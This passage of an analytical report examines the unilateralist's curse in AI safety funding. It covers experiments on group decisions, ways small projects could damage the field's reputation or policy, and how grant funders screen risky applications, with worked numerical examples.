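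The game from the fifth experiment shows how the mistake arises. Baldava reconstructs it in *Unilateralist*, a simulation written for a Santa Fe Institute course in 2025. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses B, in which case everyone gets whatever is in B. Each player receives a private hint pointing to one of the boxes. The hint's stated strength, between 51% and 100%, is the probability that it is right. Players decide in advance how strong a hint towards B must be before they will choose B.

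A lone player should act on any hint towards B, however weak. In a group, the reasoning about decisive votes applies again, so the player must weigh that hint against the others' decisions to leave B closed. The best common threshold, t, is the one at which these two pieces of evidence exactly balance. For n players, it satisfies:

t / (1 − t) × (t / (2 − t))^(n − 1) = 1

The first part is the odds in favour of B from the player's own hint, and the second is the evidence from the other players. Another player leaves B closed with probability t² if the prize is in B, and with probability t(2 − t) if it is in A. The ratio, t / (2 − t), is below one, so each additional player who leaves B closed is evidence against the prize being there. The player's own hint has to be stronger to compensate.

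In Baldava's approximation of the results, players in a group of three typically required a hint of about 76% when the prize was one cent. This threshold rose by only 0.025 percentage points for each extra player. The table compares the players' threshold with the best common threshold. Its last two columns give the chance that the group opens B when the prize is in A, and the final column accounts for the wide variation between players in Baldava's simulation.

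| Players | Best threshold | Typical threshold | B wrongly opened: best threshold | B wrongly opened: typical players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 76% | 19% | 21% |
| 5 | 82% | 76% | 16% | 32% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% | 12% | 54% |
| 40 | 96% | 77% | 6% | 95% |

The players required much stronger evidence than a lone player would need, and in a group of three their caution was about right. Their mistake was keeping almost the same threshold as the group grew. In a group of 40, someone almost always had a misleading hint strong enough to act on, so the group opened B nearly every time and won little more often than it would have by tossing a coin. Players who used the best threshold would do better in larger groups, because someone would probably have a nearly certain hint.

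When the prize rose from one cent to a dollar, players typically raised their thresholds by about 4.4 points. Mathematically, the size of the prize should make no difference, since a player should open the same box to win a dollar as to win a cent. The higher threshold of about 80% was too cautious for three players but still far too low for 40. Fear of responsibility would explain the change, which fits the finding by Lewis and colleagues that this fear matters most in small groups with high stakes. A dollar is a small stake, though, so the game is weak evidence about how a funder would treat a decision that could affect a whole field.

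Earlier studies had found that responsibility for others made people more likely to delegate. *Deciding for others alters metacognition, leading to responsibility aversion* found that people also became less sure of their decisions when those decisions affected others. A funder who hesitates over a risky grant may therefore have real doubts, not just a wish to avoid blame. Those doubts would still be a poor guide if they grew with the funder's sense of responsibility rather than with the number of other people who could approve the grant.

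### Why people overlook what inaction tells them

Most players in the box game apparently didn't ask what it would mean if everyone else left B closed, though they had good reason to. Caviola, one of the paper's authors, gives it the subtitle "Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning" on a list of publications. Economists developed a theory of this failure to explain why bidders pay too much at auctions.

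*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes people who correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. Such a person might correctly predict that most funders will reject a proposal but not treat the rejections as evidence that the funders have seen something wrong with it.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) describes a game that shows the effect. Alice and Bob each have a wallet containing between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only what is in their own. An auctioneer takes both wallets and sells them together. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Alice has $30, expects Bob to have $50 on average, and so bids $80. If Bob reasons in the same way, Alice will win only when he has less than $30. In those cases, Bob has $15 and bids $65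 on average, so Alice pays an average of $65 for two wallets that together hold $45. She overpays because she used Bob's average over all cases, although she wins only when he has less money than she does. Real people who played this game behaved much more like Alice than like rational bidders.

Eyster and Rabin measure the failure with a number, χ, between 0 and 1. A person with χ = 0 fully understands the link between others' actions and their information, and a person with χ = 1 misses it altogether. Between these extremes, the person weighs up each option by combining the two ways of thinking:

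perceived value = χ × (value if others' actions revealed nothing) + (1 − χ) × (actual expected value)

The five scientists with the dangerous virus, whose impressions are right 75% of the time, illustrate this. Suppose a good publication is worth +1 and a harmful one −1. If one scientist has a favourable impression and the other four follow theirs, there is about an 8.2% chance that all four stay silent and leave the decision to the fifth. A scientist who infers nothing from their silence still thinks publication is 75% likely to be good, and so values publishing at 8.2% × (75% − 25%), or about +0.041. The actual value, which accounts for what their silence implies, is about −0.076. The perceived value is zero when χ is 0.65, and only a scientist with a higher χ would publish.

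The scientist makes the mistake only if they miss more than half of what others' silence means. In a larger group, a scientist could understand more of it and still misjudge how much caution was needed.

The evidence on whether real people avoid the curse is mixed. Petersen's *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites research from 2003 that found firms bidding in impressively rational ways in federal auctions. In jury experiments published in 2000, individual jurors also responded to the strategic effects of a unanimity rule, although the theory predicted the juries' overall verdicts less well. But Chen and colleagues list evidence of overpayment in sales of oil leases, book rights and baseball players' contracts, as well as in many laboratory experiments. The people who avoid the curse may be those who have had the most practice and the clearest feedback. A firm that overbids for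 an oil lease eventually learns how much oil was in the ground, but community projects seldom offer such clear feedback.

People also seem to draw better conclusions from events they have observed than from events they must imagine. A funder who learns that four others have rejected an application may well take this seriously, but one who hasn't been told must think to ask what four rejections would mean, and cursed reasoners tend to miss this step.

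### How far this applies to grant applicants

Lewis and colleagues did not test grant applicants, whose situation differs in important ways from that of the players in the experiments. Players in the box game knew how many others could act and that all of them had received a hint, whereas someone with an idea for a video campaign rarely knows how many people have considered it. Others may have done nothing because they thought the campaign would be harmful, because they lacked the time, or because they never thought of it.

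This makes inaction much weaker evidence. For the fifth scientist, the deliberate silence of the other four lowered the chance that publication would be good from 75% to less than 4%. If each of the other four had only a one-in-five chance of having considered the question, their silence would lower it only to about 66%, and publishing would still look right. If each had a one-in-two chance, the figure would be about 44%, and publishing would look wrong. An applicant should therefore treat the fact that nobody has done a project as stronger evidence against it when the project is obvious, such as contacting a well-known minister, than when it is unusual.

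Applicants also have a stake in their own projects, which the players in the experiments didn't. The digital minds essay notes that people tend to favour their own ideas, and that whatever made an idea seem good to them may also keep them from noticing its flaws. An applicant may also need the grant to pay the rent. Both influences would make applicants more optimistic than the model's unbiased agents, so the experiments may understate how readily applicants act.

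Needing a grant provides some protection, because at least one funder must agree. Suppose ten people could each propose the same harmful campaign, with V* = −1, and any of five funders could pay for it. If all their errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten wants to go ahead and a 58% chance that at least one of the five would approve it. The need for funding therefore reduces the chance that the campaign goes ahead from 82% to about 48%. A reading group that meets in a free room doesn't face this check, but there is also little need to check it.

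The two tendencies that Lewis and colleagues found may affect applicants and funders differently. Applicants are numerous, often don't know about one another, and may see their own small project as a low-stakes experiment. People act too readily under these conditions. A handful of funders who believe that one bad grant could damage the whole field are more like the small, high-stakes groups in which fear of responsibility held people back. The same funder could then be right to distrust an applicant's optimism and still reject too many projects, especially if people will associate the funder with an approved project that fails but never see what a rejected project would have done.

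## How a small project could harm the whole field

A small project, such as a student group or a video channel, can harm the whole field only if its effects reach people who had nothing to do with it. It might put an audience off the subject, prompt someone to act dangerously, or misrepresent what researchers believe. It might also associate AI safety with one political party, help to pass a bad law, or keep a more capable person from doing the same work.

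### Fragile fields

Mistakes spread more easily in some fields than in others. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, calls the more vulnerable fields "fragile" in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. A field is fragile if it has no settled reputation or direction, if people in it can't tell whether they are succeeding, or if experts disagree so much that outsiders judge the problem by the people working on it. Opponents who could exploit a mistake make a field more fragile, as does information that could cause harm if it spread. Global health is relatively safe because it is huge and widely accepted, and people in it can often measure their results. AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area that 80,000 Hours recommends.

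80,000 Hours adds that a field is also at risk when things are going unexpectedly well, because random shocks are then more likely to make them worse. This argument relies on regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a typical young movement's reputation among officials scores 50 out of 100, and AI safety's scores 80. If a careless project replaces a tenth of what officials think about AI safety with the impression a typical movement makes, the score falls to 77. But if a project only adds a random impression, as likely to please as to offend, the expected score stays at 80. So the argument applies to unplanned projects only when they displace something good.

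In the August 2022 comments on *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, who then headed the fund, named four risks of projects that deal with policymakers. They could push harmful policies, make key issues partisan, give the impression that people who care about the long-term future are off-putting or incompetent, or take up space that later groups would need. Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several funders in effective altruism, replied to each point, accepting that the risks were real but saying he thought funders overrated them, especially for new projects.

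### Poisoning the well

A small project can harm the whole field by making an audience less willing to listen to anyone who later raises the same cause. Suppose two recent graduates with a small grant get a meeting with a legislator's adviser. They ask for a worldwide halt to AI development within a year and can't explain how any country would enforce it. The adviser concludes that the subject isn't serious, and the office doesn't reply when an experienced researcher with a modest proposal asks for a meeting six months later.

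80,000 Hours describes the same thing happening with donors. Someone with a new idea visits every millionaire who might be interested before thinking through the obvious objections. The donors decline and become less likely to meet the next person with a similar idea. Visible but mediocre work can cause this kind of damage without offending anyone, because people tend to judge a field by what they take to be a typical example. Ten weak papers can therefore make five good ones look less impressive.

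Moss thought this risk was easy to avoid. He argued that someone who puts policymakers off will make little progress, and so will do little beyond wasting the funder's money. Bergal disagreed, saying that people who want to meet policymakers often get somebody's attention, and that person forms an impression of them whether or not the policy goes anywhere. Bergal's argument is stronger, since the harm comes from the meeting itself and doesn't depend on the project succeeding.

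Moss also argued that press coverage and credible allies, including several billionaires, would shape policymakers' opinions far more than any small project could. Within four months, prosecutors had charged one of those billionaires, Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud after the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. 80,000 Hours calls the collapse a huge setback for the reputation of every area he had claimed to support. Moss was wrong about how reliable the allies were, but the episode supports his view that they matter more than small projects, since a famous donor did the damage. 80,000 Hours also says that a project with a low profile is unlikely to attract much attention if it fails.

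The press sometimes treats small projects as representative of the whole field. *Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price, discusses a 2023 *Washington Post* article on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". The article quoted critics who said the claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". It used campus activity, which is cheap and mostly run by students, to characterise the field for a national readership. It is unknown how many readers became less willing to listen as a result.

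### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of the field argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, and Britain's House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. If the critics are right, a project that raises alarm about extinction does harm even when it succeeds, and it gives people who work on present harms a good reason to oppose the field.

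*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into two steps. Talk of extinction must first have some effect, such as more hype and investment, and that effect must then distract people from present harms. The first step is doubtful for investment, because the release of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. But according to the paper, some distraction could occur if a message is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms.

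In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

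Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table compares ratings of immediate harms between people who saw those headlines and the control group. An adjusted P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

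| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
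| Seriousness | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with a larger sample. The only clear effect on people's views of immediate harms was increased concern. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

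These are good experiments, but they measured the opinions of paid survey participants who had read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether extinction talk affects what institutions fund, regulate or put on their agendas. A legislature has time for only a few AI bills a year, so one subject could displace another even if every legislator cared about both.

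A project about extinction might also fail to move a general audience. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to picture exponential growth. They say messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. If so, the most likely harm from a clumsy video about extinction is wasted money.

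### When a radical group embarrasses a moderate one

Protest worries cautious funders more than headlines do, because one group's tactics may change how people see the rest of the movement. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on December 2, 2026. Nobody else had to agree to the strike or fund it. A policy researcher in Washington might reasonably fear that officials will now associate AI safety with it.

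Social scientists who have studied this problem in other movements call a movement's more extreme groups its "radical flank". Such a flank could make moderates look unreasonable by association or more reasonable by comparison. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Support for the moderate group rose when a radical one was also present.

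Later work mostly agrees. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* summarises a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who found that radical groups usually change support for moderate ones, and that many studies report gains. The important exception is violence, which seems to make losses more likely, and the backlash then often reaches the moderates too. In Germany, activists from Last Generation glued themselves to roads, and the news coverage focused on extremism and crime rather than their demands. One researcher who studied that coverage thinks the blockades probably hurt the cause, perhaps because drivers saw them as crossing a moral line.

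Public anger doesn't always spread even that far. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests lowered support for the protesters but, compared with moderate protests, increased people's concern about climate change and their intention to act. This surprised one of the researchers, because earlier studies of other movements had found that extreme protest reduced support for the cause itself.

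A hunger strike endangers only the striker, so the finding about violence doesn't apply directly. The climate results suggest that it could even help moderate AI safety organisations. That benefit depends on the audience knowing of a moderate group to compare the striker with. Most people can name a conventional environmental charity, but someone who first hears of AI safety through a hunger strike may know of no other organisation in the field, and so judge the whole field by the striker.

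### Hazardous framing

A hazardous framing convinces people that AI is important but leads them to do something dangerous about it. For example, a small think tank might tell a government that whoever builds the most capable AI first will dominate the world economy, and that such a system might escape human control. The think tank hopes ministers will slow AI development, but they remember only the first claim and start a national programme to build the system first.

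Fear of a German bomb had a similar effect on the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who at first kept the possibility of an atomic bomb to himself but later helped develop one. In AI, people who took the technology's dangers seriously helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, which now build some of the most capable systems in the world. Whether this was harmful depends on what would have happened otherwise. Many of the same researchers might have done similar work at companies that cared less about safety, so the warnings may have changed which companies lead AI development more than how fast it advances.

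The way a message is framed can also push someone towards violence. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) describes rising threats against AI companies and an attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about the accused man's mental health emerged when he appeared in court in July. A message that leaves nearly everyone calm could still badly affect a very small number of people, and its author would be unlikely to know in advance.

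AI enthusiasts, as well as safety campaigners, spread such messages. Experts interviewed by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, also blame them for describing AI as inevitable and disruptive, because that can make people feel desperate. One more small project adds little to the frightening talk about AI, but its wording still matters. A video that calls individual executives murderers carries a risk that a video about laboratory safety rules does not.

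### Misrepresenting the field's claims

Simplifying a claim can change its meaning. In a frequently cited survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human-level AI leading to outcomes such as human extinction. A one-minute video could easily turn this into "AI scientists expect human extinction". Viewers who later look up the survey will find that half of the respondents put the chance at 5% or less, and they may then distrust the field's accurate claims as well.

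Statements about risk become distorted even when no one exaggerates deliberately. *The anti-AI uprising is here* (Bright, 2026) quotes a former Anthropic researcher's claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The essay then supports this with one current employee's estimate of a 10% chance within ten years. Both statements are alarming, but one person's estimate can't establish what a whole industry believes, and the time periods differ.

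The best-documented case of a lasting misrepresentation comes from 80,000 Hours itself. When it was a new organisation with little money, it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. It wasn't sure this was the best option, but saw an easy way to get publicity. Many people still think earning to give is its main recommendation, despite several statements that most people shouldn't do it. Journalists copied earlier articles, and the message attracted supporters who agreed with it. The early promotion shaped the public image of a whole movement for years.

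A project can also mislead people by being too reassuring. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists "safety-washing", work that makes dangerous AI look safe and encourages complacency, among the fund's main concerns. For example, an AI company might sponsor a series of cheerful public events about its safety research that leave the audience believing the main problems are solved.

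Fear of misrepresentation can also stop accurate work from starting. Robert Miles makes YouTube videos that explain AI safety research to the public. The team behind the AI Risk Mitigation Fund was the first to fund them, through the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 round. Other funders at the time were sceptical of any public technical communication beyond academic papers and dense blog posts. The team made the grant partly to find out whether such videos could work.

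The fund renewed its support with $60,000 in 2020. *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* reports that, at the time of the earlier grant, the videos on Miles's own channel were averaging about 20,000 views, while those he presented on Computerphile, a popular computing channel, often passed 100,000. Some of the Computerphile videos covered quite technical subjects, including corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund later called the first grant "one of our better grants historically" and said the videos had brought accurate messages to hundreds of thousands of new people.

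The funder is judging its own decision here, and view counts don't measure what people learned. Even so, the case counts against treating public communication as dangerous in general. Miles knew the research well, and the sceptics worried about the format when they could have looked at the presenter. Someone who understood the research less well could have made videos in the same format with much worse effects.

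### Making the issue partisan

If voters come to associate AI safety with one party, politicians in the other party may oppose safety proposals regardless of their merits. This could begin when a small campaign group that wants quick results works with the most receptive legislators, who happen to belong to the same party. The group's staff start to use that party's language. A rival politician then attacks the group to please supporters, and a safety bill that might have passed with votes from both sides stalls.

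Moss thought elections were far more likely than ordinary policy work to make an issue partisan. He cited Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress as a Democrat, which drew on themes from effective altruism and had support from two of the party's largest donors. Moss considered the campaign one of the riskiest things the community had done, but he saw almost no sign that it had made concern for the long-term future partisan. Bergal agreed that a typical grant was very unlikely to make an issue partisan.

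The test was weaker than it sounds because Flynn lost in the primary, as Moss acknowledged, so no Republican ever had to run against him. If he had reached the general election, Republicans would have had a reason to attack his campaign's ideas.

By 2026, some conservative commentators were already treating AI protesters as the latest version of opponents their readers disliked. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) presented the demonstrations as staged. In *The ship may have sailed on nonviolence*, a post on a site known for its hostility to climate activism, Worrall (2026) called the activists "human extinction radicals" and joked that climate activism was "so 2025". The German research on climate protests similarly found that right-leaning outlets were more likely to present protest as criminal or extremist.

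The general public seems less divided. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences, tested whether people on the left prefer government regulation of AI to self-regulation by companies more strongly than people on the right do, and found a modest difference. Views depended much more clearly on whether people saw AI as risky, and those who did favoured safety over innovation by a wider margin. The field therefore still has broad support to lose. A project that recruits protesters for one party's rally would put more of that support at risk than one that briefs legislators from both parties.

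### Pushing a harmful policy

A project might also succeed in changing the law but make things worse. Suppose a small group persuades a legislature to regulate only AI systems trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Developers soon learn to build dangerous systems below the limit. Legislators believe they have dealt with the problem and are reluctant to revisit it, so the law leaves the country less protected than if the group had waited for a better proposal.

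Well-meaning people sometimes support flawed bills. Some effective altruists supported a British bill that would have given public bodies new duties towards future generations. Larks and Myers (2022) shared its aims but argued in *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* that the draft could seriously damage welfare in both the short and the long term. The bill didn't become law.

That outcome fits Moss's reply that lobbyists, officials, journalists and think tanks all try to influence legislation, and that a proposal rarely passes without support from several of them. The process often weakens good ideas, but it also stops many bad ones and exposes a proposal to people with different interests. Bergal conceded that this kind of harm was very unlikely for most grants, and said it mainly arises when a project is unusually good at getting things done.

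An inexperienced group is more likely to propose a bad policy, but an experienced, well-connected group is more likely to get its policy passed. If the inexperienced group has a 50% chance of choosing a harmful policy and a 0.1% chance of getting it enacted, while the experienced group's chances are 10% and 5%, the experienced group is ten times as likely to cause a harmful law. A funder that looks only at applicants' seniority would miss this, and would do better to study the policy they want.

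Moss added that funders seldom consider what happens if they refuse. Officials will hear from someone, and it may be a lobbyist whose proposals are worse. Bergal replied that the projects the fund had turned down didn't seem to offer much benefit, because their requests to policymakers weren't very good.

### Occupying a niche

Even a competent project can do harm by discouraging others from starting similar ones. For example, a graduate might use a small grant to set up a national AI safety organisation, build a website and introduce it to a few officials. A former civil servant who had been thinking of starting something similar sees the website and takes a different job. If the graduate then loses interest, the country is left without a working organisation.

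Moss doubted that one group could block others, since governments are large and offer many points of access. Bergal accepted this but said that other people who share the field's goals may think the space is taken, or feel obliged to work with whoever is already there. Bergal had seen this happen to other projects in effective altruism, and so has 80,000 Hours. It says that announcing its own research on careers delayed similar projects by others in the community. It has also heard several people say they wouldn't start a local effective altruism group because one already existed, and the existing group then became inactive.

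These are anecdotes, but the mechanism is simple, and some of the people reporting it caused it themselves. A project can also be net-negative even if everything it does directly is useful. Suppose a national group would do $100,000 worth of good but has a 25% chance of deterring a better team that would do $500,000 worth. The expected loss is $125,000, so the group leaves the world $25,000 worse off on average. If the chance is only 10%, the group leaves the world $50,000 better off on average.

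Holding back can do the same kind of harm. 80,000 Hours warns that qualified people sometimes leave a gap they have noticed because they assume somebody else has it covered or somebody better will come along. If the former civil servant in the example never existed, the country is probably better off with an amateur organisation than with none.

### Harm concentrated in a few extreme cases

Most small projects probably do no lasting damage by any of these routes, but the problem would still be serious if a few did an enormous amount. Effective altruists often argue that the best charities do far more good than typical ones, so a few account for most of the benefit. Kokotajlo and Oprea, in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), argue that the same reasoning applies to harm. The worst projects may do orders of magnitude more damage than those that are merely useless or slightly harmful.

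One argument is that a project's impact depends on many factors multiplied together, such as how many people it reaches, how much it changes their minds and how much power they have. When several factors happen to be large at once, the impact is huge, but not necessarily good. Another argument is that a project can occupy a niche that someone else would have filled. If it prevents them from achieving a great success, the loss is as large as that success would have been.

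A type of project can do harm on average even if nearly every project of that type does good. Suppose each small video project has a 99.9% chance of doing $10,000 worth of good and a 0.1% chance of doing $15 million worth of harm. The expected value is about $9,990 minus $15,000, a loss of roughly $5,000 per project. A funder who backed 100 of them would have a 90% chance of seeing no harm. Even with 820 grants, about as many as the Long-Term Future Fund made, that chance would be 44%. A clean record over several years is therefore weak evidence that a type of project is safe.

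These numbers are invented, and a similar chance of an enormous success would reverse the result. If one project in a thousand did $30 million worth of good, the average would be comfortably positive, though merely doubling that project's benefits wouldn't matter. Kokotajlo and Oprea ask funders to consider both extremes, but nobody has measured either for small AI safety grants.

Rare disasters also call for different caution from that in the mathematical model, where funders seldom misjudge a badly harmful project. If every application looks the same until something goes wrong, all the funders will miss the danger, and raising the bar will mostly remove ordinary projects. A funder who fears extreme harm should look for the specific features that make it possible, such as a large audience, access to powerful officials or information that could help someone build a weapon.

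### How fragile the field is in 2026

The fragility argument took shape when few people outside a small circle talked about catastrophic risks from AI. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. In October 2026, Bright wrote for general readers that AI "may simply kill us all", at the end of a list that included copyright, energy use and lost jobs.

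One more version of a message usually matters less to people who have already heard it many times. Suppose someone's opinion of the field is the average of every impression they have received. A terrible video would then make up 2% of the opinion of a person who has encountered the subject 49 times before, but all of the opinion of someone new to it. 80,000 Hours agrees that reputational risk is a much smaller concern in a field that is already large and well established. This weakens the case against ordinary videos, courses and student groups in countries where AI risk is regularly in the news.

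People remember a firebombing better than dozens of panel discussions, so averages can understate the effect of a single event. A field with more public attention also has more opponents looking for an embarrassing story. Some other conditions for fragility haven't changed much. Experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and a campaign group still has little way of telling whether its work has reduced the risk.

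The argument from things going unusually well has probably aged worst. It gives people a reason to avoid disturbing the field only if they think the field is doing better than expected. Someone who believes that AI companies are heading for disaster, as hunger strikers presumably do, should draw the opposite conclusion, since a random change to a bad situation is more likely to improve it. Cautious funders and impatient activists may therefore disagree less about how dangerous a project is than about how well things were going before it.

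First impressions still matter with the many governments, professions and religious communities that have had little direct contact with anyone from AI safety, even if their members have seen the headlines. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for presenting extinction as the most important AI risk while people in the global South face more immediate harms, such as the disinformation already seen in Kenya. A visiting campaigner who repeats a talk written for California could confirm that criticism in a single meeting. Moss limited his replies to Western democracies and said that conditions elsewhere were very different. A funder could accept nearly all of his replies when assessing an English-language video channel and still ask hard questions about a $10,000 trip to brief a ministry that nobody in the field has met.

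## How funders screen projects when any one of them can say yes

A funder that receives such a request must decide how hard to look for harm and whose advice to trust. It must also decide how to interpret other funders' decisions, since the applicant may already have asked several of them and can ask others after a refusal.

### One enthusiastic manager and one sceptical adviser

In 2022, in the comments on *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, the fund's managers explained how they handled these decisions. The fund has since closed, and its managers may have changed their practice before it did, but few funders of small grants have described their rules so openly.

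Asya Bergal, then head of the fund, set a much higher bar for projects that involved meeting policymakers than for research on policy. The fund regularly paid for policy research, including work by PhD students, but Bergal could think of only three grants in the previous year for work that involved policymakers, two of them for new projects. Experience in policy counted strongly in an applicant's favour.

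The fund also set a higher bar for organisations than for other projects, because an organisation may carry on after the fund has stopped believing in it. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of doing $10,000 worth of harm a year. If it ends after a year, the expected harm is $2,000. If it becomes an organisation that runs for five years, the expected harm is $10,000, even if the fund withdraws after the first year and other donors pay for the rest.

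Managers sometimes turned a project down because of something they had heard in confidence about the applicant. They didn't tell the applicant what they had heard or from whom. People probably speak more frankly about a former colleague in confidence, but the applicant can't correct mistakes in what they say.

For borderline policy projects, Bergal relied heavily on people who worked in policy. They knew more than the fund's managers, and a badly run project could damage their own work, so Bergal thought they had a stake in the decision. They disagreed surprisingly often, so whether a project got funded could depend on whom the fund asked. Another manager said the fund rarely consulted more than one or two experts, but probably wouldn't make a policy or biology grant if the expert was negative about it.

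The rule among the managers was more permissive. The fund generally backed an application if at least one manager was excited about it, and another manager had to meet a high bar to veto it. This is a unilateralist situation inside a single fund, though probably a mild one. Bergal gave each application to one main evaluator, so fewer people may have studied it closely than the number of managers suggests. Bergal's choice of evaluator therefore mattered a good deal. Oliver Habryka, probably the manager most sceptical of policy work, was the main evaluator for almost none of the policy applications.

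A sceptical adviser can offset much of the risk from enthusiastic managers. If any of three managers could alone approve the video series that would do $100,000 worth of harm, and estimates were typically off by the same amount, it would be funded 40% of the time. Requiring one outside adviser to also judge it worthwhile would cut this to 6%, below the 16% for a single manager with no adviser. A series that would do $100,000 worth of good would be funded about 84% of the time with either the single manager or the three managers and their adviser. These figures assume that the adviser's errors are independent of the managers'. An adviser who had learned about the subject from the same people as the managers had would offer less protection.

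### When checking for harm pays

Ian David Moss, who thought funders overrated these risks, said that most funders judged risk by general impression. He said they seldom listed the specific ways a project could do harm, gave each a probability and compared the total with the benefits. Bergal agreed that it would be nice to have such an analysis for every application, but said the fund had limited time and should spend it on projects with unusually large potential benefits.

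An example with invented numbers shows when the time would be well spent. Suppose an introductory course has a 25% chance of doing 10 units of good, a chance h of doing 30 units of harm, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 2.5 − 30h, which is zero when h is 8.3%.

A fund can ask a reviewer to check a course for harm before paying for it. The reviewer stops half of the courses that would do harm, but also a fifth of those that would do good. The expected value with a review is 2 − 15h. The table compares this with funding every course and with refusing every course.

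| Chance of harm, h | Fund every course | Review first | Refuse every course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 15% | −2.0 | −0.25 | 0 |

Review does more good than harm only if h is above 3.3%. Below that, the good courses the reviewer stops are worth more than the harm the reviewer prevents. Above 13.3%, the reviewer misses so many harmful courses that the fund should refuse every course.

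The general rule is that a free review pays when:

share of harmful projects stopped × chance of harm × size of harm > share of good projects stopped × chance of success × size of benefit

The size of the possible harm therefore matters as much as its probability. If a failed course could do only 3 units of harm, as a reading group might, a review would be worth doing only if the chance of harm were above 33%. If it could do 300 units, a review would be worth doing once the chance of harm passed 0.33%. This supports the fund's practice of looking harder at projects that involve policymakers, as long as those projects could do much more harm.

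A reviewer must also be able to tell good projects from harmful ones. Rejecting half of each would halve the expected value of funding everything. That is an improvement only if the average project does harm, and in that case the fund would do better to reject them all.

Reviews take time too, and they prevent less harm when a refused applicant can go elsewhere. Suppose each review takes effort worth 0.1 units. If nobody else will fund the course, a review is worthwhile once h is above 4%. If 80% of refused applicants later find another funder, whether their courses are good or harmful, a review changes the outcome only a fifth as often, and h must be above 6.7%. A funder therefore has less reason to review applications when other funders are careless, even though the field needs reviews more.

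### When 99 funders refuse and one pays

An outreach campaign can go ahead if one funder thinks it would do good and pays the full cost, even if 99 others refuse to fund it because they think it would do harm.

A harmful project can get funded even when each funder is very accurate. If 100 funders each independently recognised a harmful campaign 99% of the time, at least one would still fund it 63% of the time.

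The refusals could be strong evidence against the campaign if the hundredth funder knew about them. On the assumptions used earlier to calculate the best bar, a funder who estimates the campaign's value at $100,000 should expect it to do only about $50,000 worth of good. If that funder learned that 99 others had each independently estimated its value to be below zero, the funder should instead expect roughly $200,000 worth of harm.

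Few applicants receive 99 refusals, and few of those refusals would be independent judgements about harm. A funder more often hears of one or two refusals and has to interpret them.

### What the next funder can learn from a refusal

What a later funder can infer from an earlier funder's refusal depends on the bar the earlier funder used. A funder who backs anything of positive value refuses only projects that look harmful or useless, while one with little money also refuses many that look good.

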